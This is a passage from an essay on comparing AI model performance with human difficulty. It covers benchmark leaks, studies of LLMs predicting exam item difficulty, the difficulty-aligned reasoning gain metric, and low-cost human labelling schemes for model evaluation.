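Leaks can be difficult to distinguish from real progress. Opus 4.6's time horizon fell sharply when METR removed the public tasks, mostly because of a few tasks about optimising AI systems. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on those tasks, and the model is also strong on similar work elsewhere. METR thinks the drop shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate. Keeping anchor tasks private reduces the suspicion of leaks, but outsiders then have to trust whoever holds them.

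### Can models predict what people find hard?

If models could predict human difficulty accurately, developers could label large tests cheaply, but asking models directly doesn't work very well. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) compared ten models' difficulty ratings of 1,031 questions from ENEM, Brazil's national high-school exam, with official difficulties based on students' answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rank correlation over all the questions, 0.37, which corresponds to putting about 63% of question pairs in the right order.

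All ten models rated the questions too easy. OpenAI's o3 rated them about three points too low on a ten-point scale. Even the most accurate model had a typical error of 1.40 points, larger than the 1.19 that would have come from giving every question the average rating. Adding a constant to a model's ratings can correct their average but can't improve how they rank the questions. The models saw English translations, and written descriptions in place of pictures, so the test may understate what a newer model could do with the original page.

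A model that is better at answering questions isn't necessarily better at judging their difficulty. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) asked models to label 1,443 reading and writing questions as easy, medium or hard. GPT-4.1 did best, with an agreement of 0.578, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The more capable GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty. A much smaller language model trained on about 1,000 labelled questions reached 0.625, so training on some human labels may help more than using a stronger model.

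Having a model imitate students can work better. Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (*Take Out Your Calculators*, 2026) simulated classrooms of students at four ability levels answering 631 mathematics questions from a US national assessment. The share of simulated students who answered a question correctly correlated with real students' results at up to 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12.

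Acquaye and colleagues report that models weaker at mathematics simulated students better, which would explain why strong models struggle to predict human mistakes. But the pattern isn't consistent. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the questions itself and had correlations of 0.58 to 0.62, higher than the 0.42 to 0.44 of Llama 3 8B, which solved 81%. The Gemma models did best, but may have done so for reasons other than weak mathematics.

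More specific instructions can also help. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* gives each simulated student a profile of which of five fraction skills the student has and hasn't mastered. With Gemini 3.0 Flash, the rank correlation with real difficulty rose from 0.24 without these profiles to 0.86 with random ones. It reached 0.90 when the mix of profiles matched that of the real students, but finding that mix required the students' answers, which the method is meant to replace. The test had only 15 items, all on subtracting fractions.

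A model's reasoning may help predict difficulty even when its ratings don't. Park and colleagues found a correlation of 0.59 between students' error rates and the length of the models' answers. The models used about 6,000 more tokens on an item that 80% of students missed than on one that 20% missed. The fractions study cites work from 2026 in which the number of steps in a model's solution and the misconceptions the model listed helped predict the difficulty of new mathematics questions.

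These results come from school exams, where written questions and students' mistakes are plentiful. They don't show that a model can predict which photographs or website tasks people would find trivial. Using predictions to choose which items to show people first might still save money, but if predictions replaced the final human labels, what counts as easy would again depend on models.

### Reporting both kinds of difficulty

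A developer can report human difficulty on one axis and the model's success rate on the other. In the earlier example of 1,000 items, this takes only four numbers. The model solved 450 easy items and failed 50, and it solved 350 hard items and failed 150.

Some researchers already report results this way. *The Shared Word* groups each model's accuracy by how many human judgments were correct. Aya Expanse 32B, for example, solved 18% of the puzzles for which all three judgments were wrong and 47% of those for which all three were right. *HumanVQA* counts the items that people solved and the model missed, and the reverse. People solved 28 items that Gemini 3.8 Flash missed, and every model solved between 32 and 71 items that people missed.

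Park and colleagues take the idea furthest. They divide the Korean problems into an easy group, which at most 50% of students missed, a medium group, and a hard group, which at least 76% missed. In each group they calculate the share of items, $S$, on which a model's error rate is above the students', leaving out ties. They then compare results with and without long reasoning:

$$\text{DRG} = (S_{\text{hard}}^{\text{off}} - S_{\text{hard}}^{\text{on}}) - (S_{\text{easy}}^{\text{off}} - S_{\text{easy}}^{\text{on}})$$

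A positive value of this *difficulty-aligned reasoning gain* (DRG) means that reasoning reduced the model's shortfall more on the hard items. Among five models that scored between 86% and 99%, DRG values spanned 22 percentage points, so similar total scores did hide different patterns. The paper's other main example is less convincing because it describes Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 as reaching comparable accuracy, but their scores with the most reasoning were 31.9% and 49.3%.

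DRG is also a risky summary for an overseer because it measures a change. Suppose reasoning cuts a model's share of below-human results from 90% to 30% on hard items and from 95% to 55% on easy ones. Its DRG is +20, which Park and colleagues would class as high, yet the model still does worse than students on more than half of the easy items. Reporting the results for each group separately would show this.

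The 339 Korean problems also leave out most of the simplest questions, because the published error rates cover only questions worth three or four points. In this set, a problem that half the students missed still counts as easy. Many exams publish results in a similar way, so an overseer who relies on them may have no human data for the tasks that people would most trust a model with.

These examples all come from research papers rather than developers' reports on new models. *KCSAT-ML* has three authors, two of whom work at NAVER Cloud, so at least one developer has the expertise to do this for its own releases.

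A basic version needn't take much of people's time. In the 1,000-item example, the developer could have five people try each of the 200 items the model failed and a random 100 of the 800 it solved. Labelling everything would take 5,000 human answers, but this takes 1,500, or about 12 and a half hours at half a minute per answer. If the people identify all 50 easy failures correctly, sampling error would typically leave the estimated failure rate on easy items within one percentage point of the true 10%.

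Five people give only a rough label. If "easy" means that at least four of them succeed, an item that 95% of people can solve will qualify 98% of the time, but an item that only 60% can solve will still qualify 34% of the time. The developer could have more people try the items near the boundary. Human answers would also help to catch faulty answer keys. If the model and all five people give the same answer and it doesn't match the key, the key is probably wrong.
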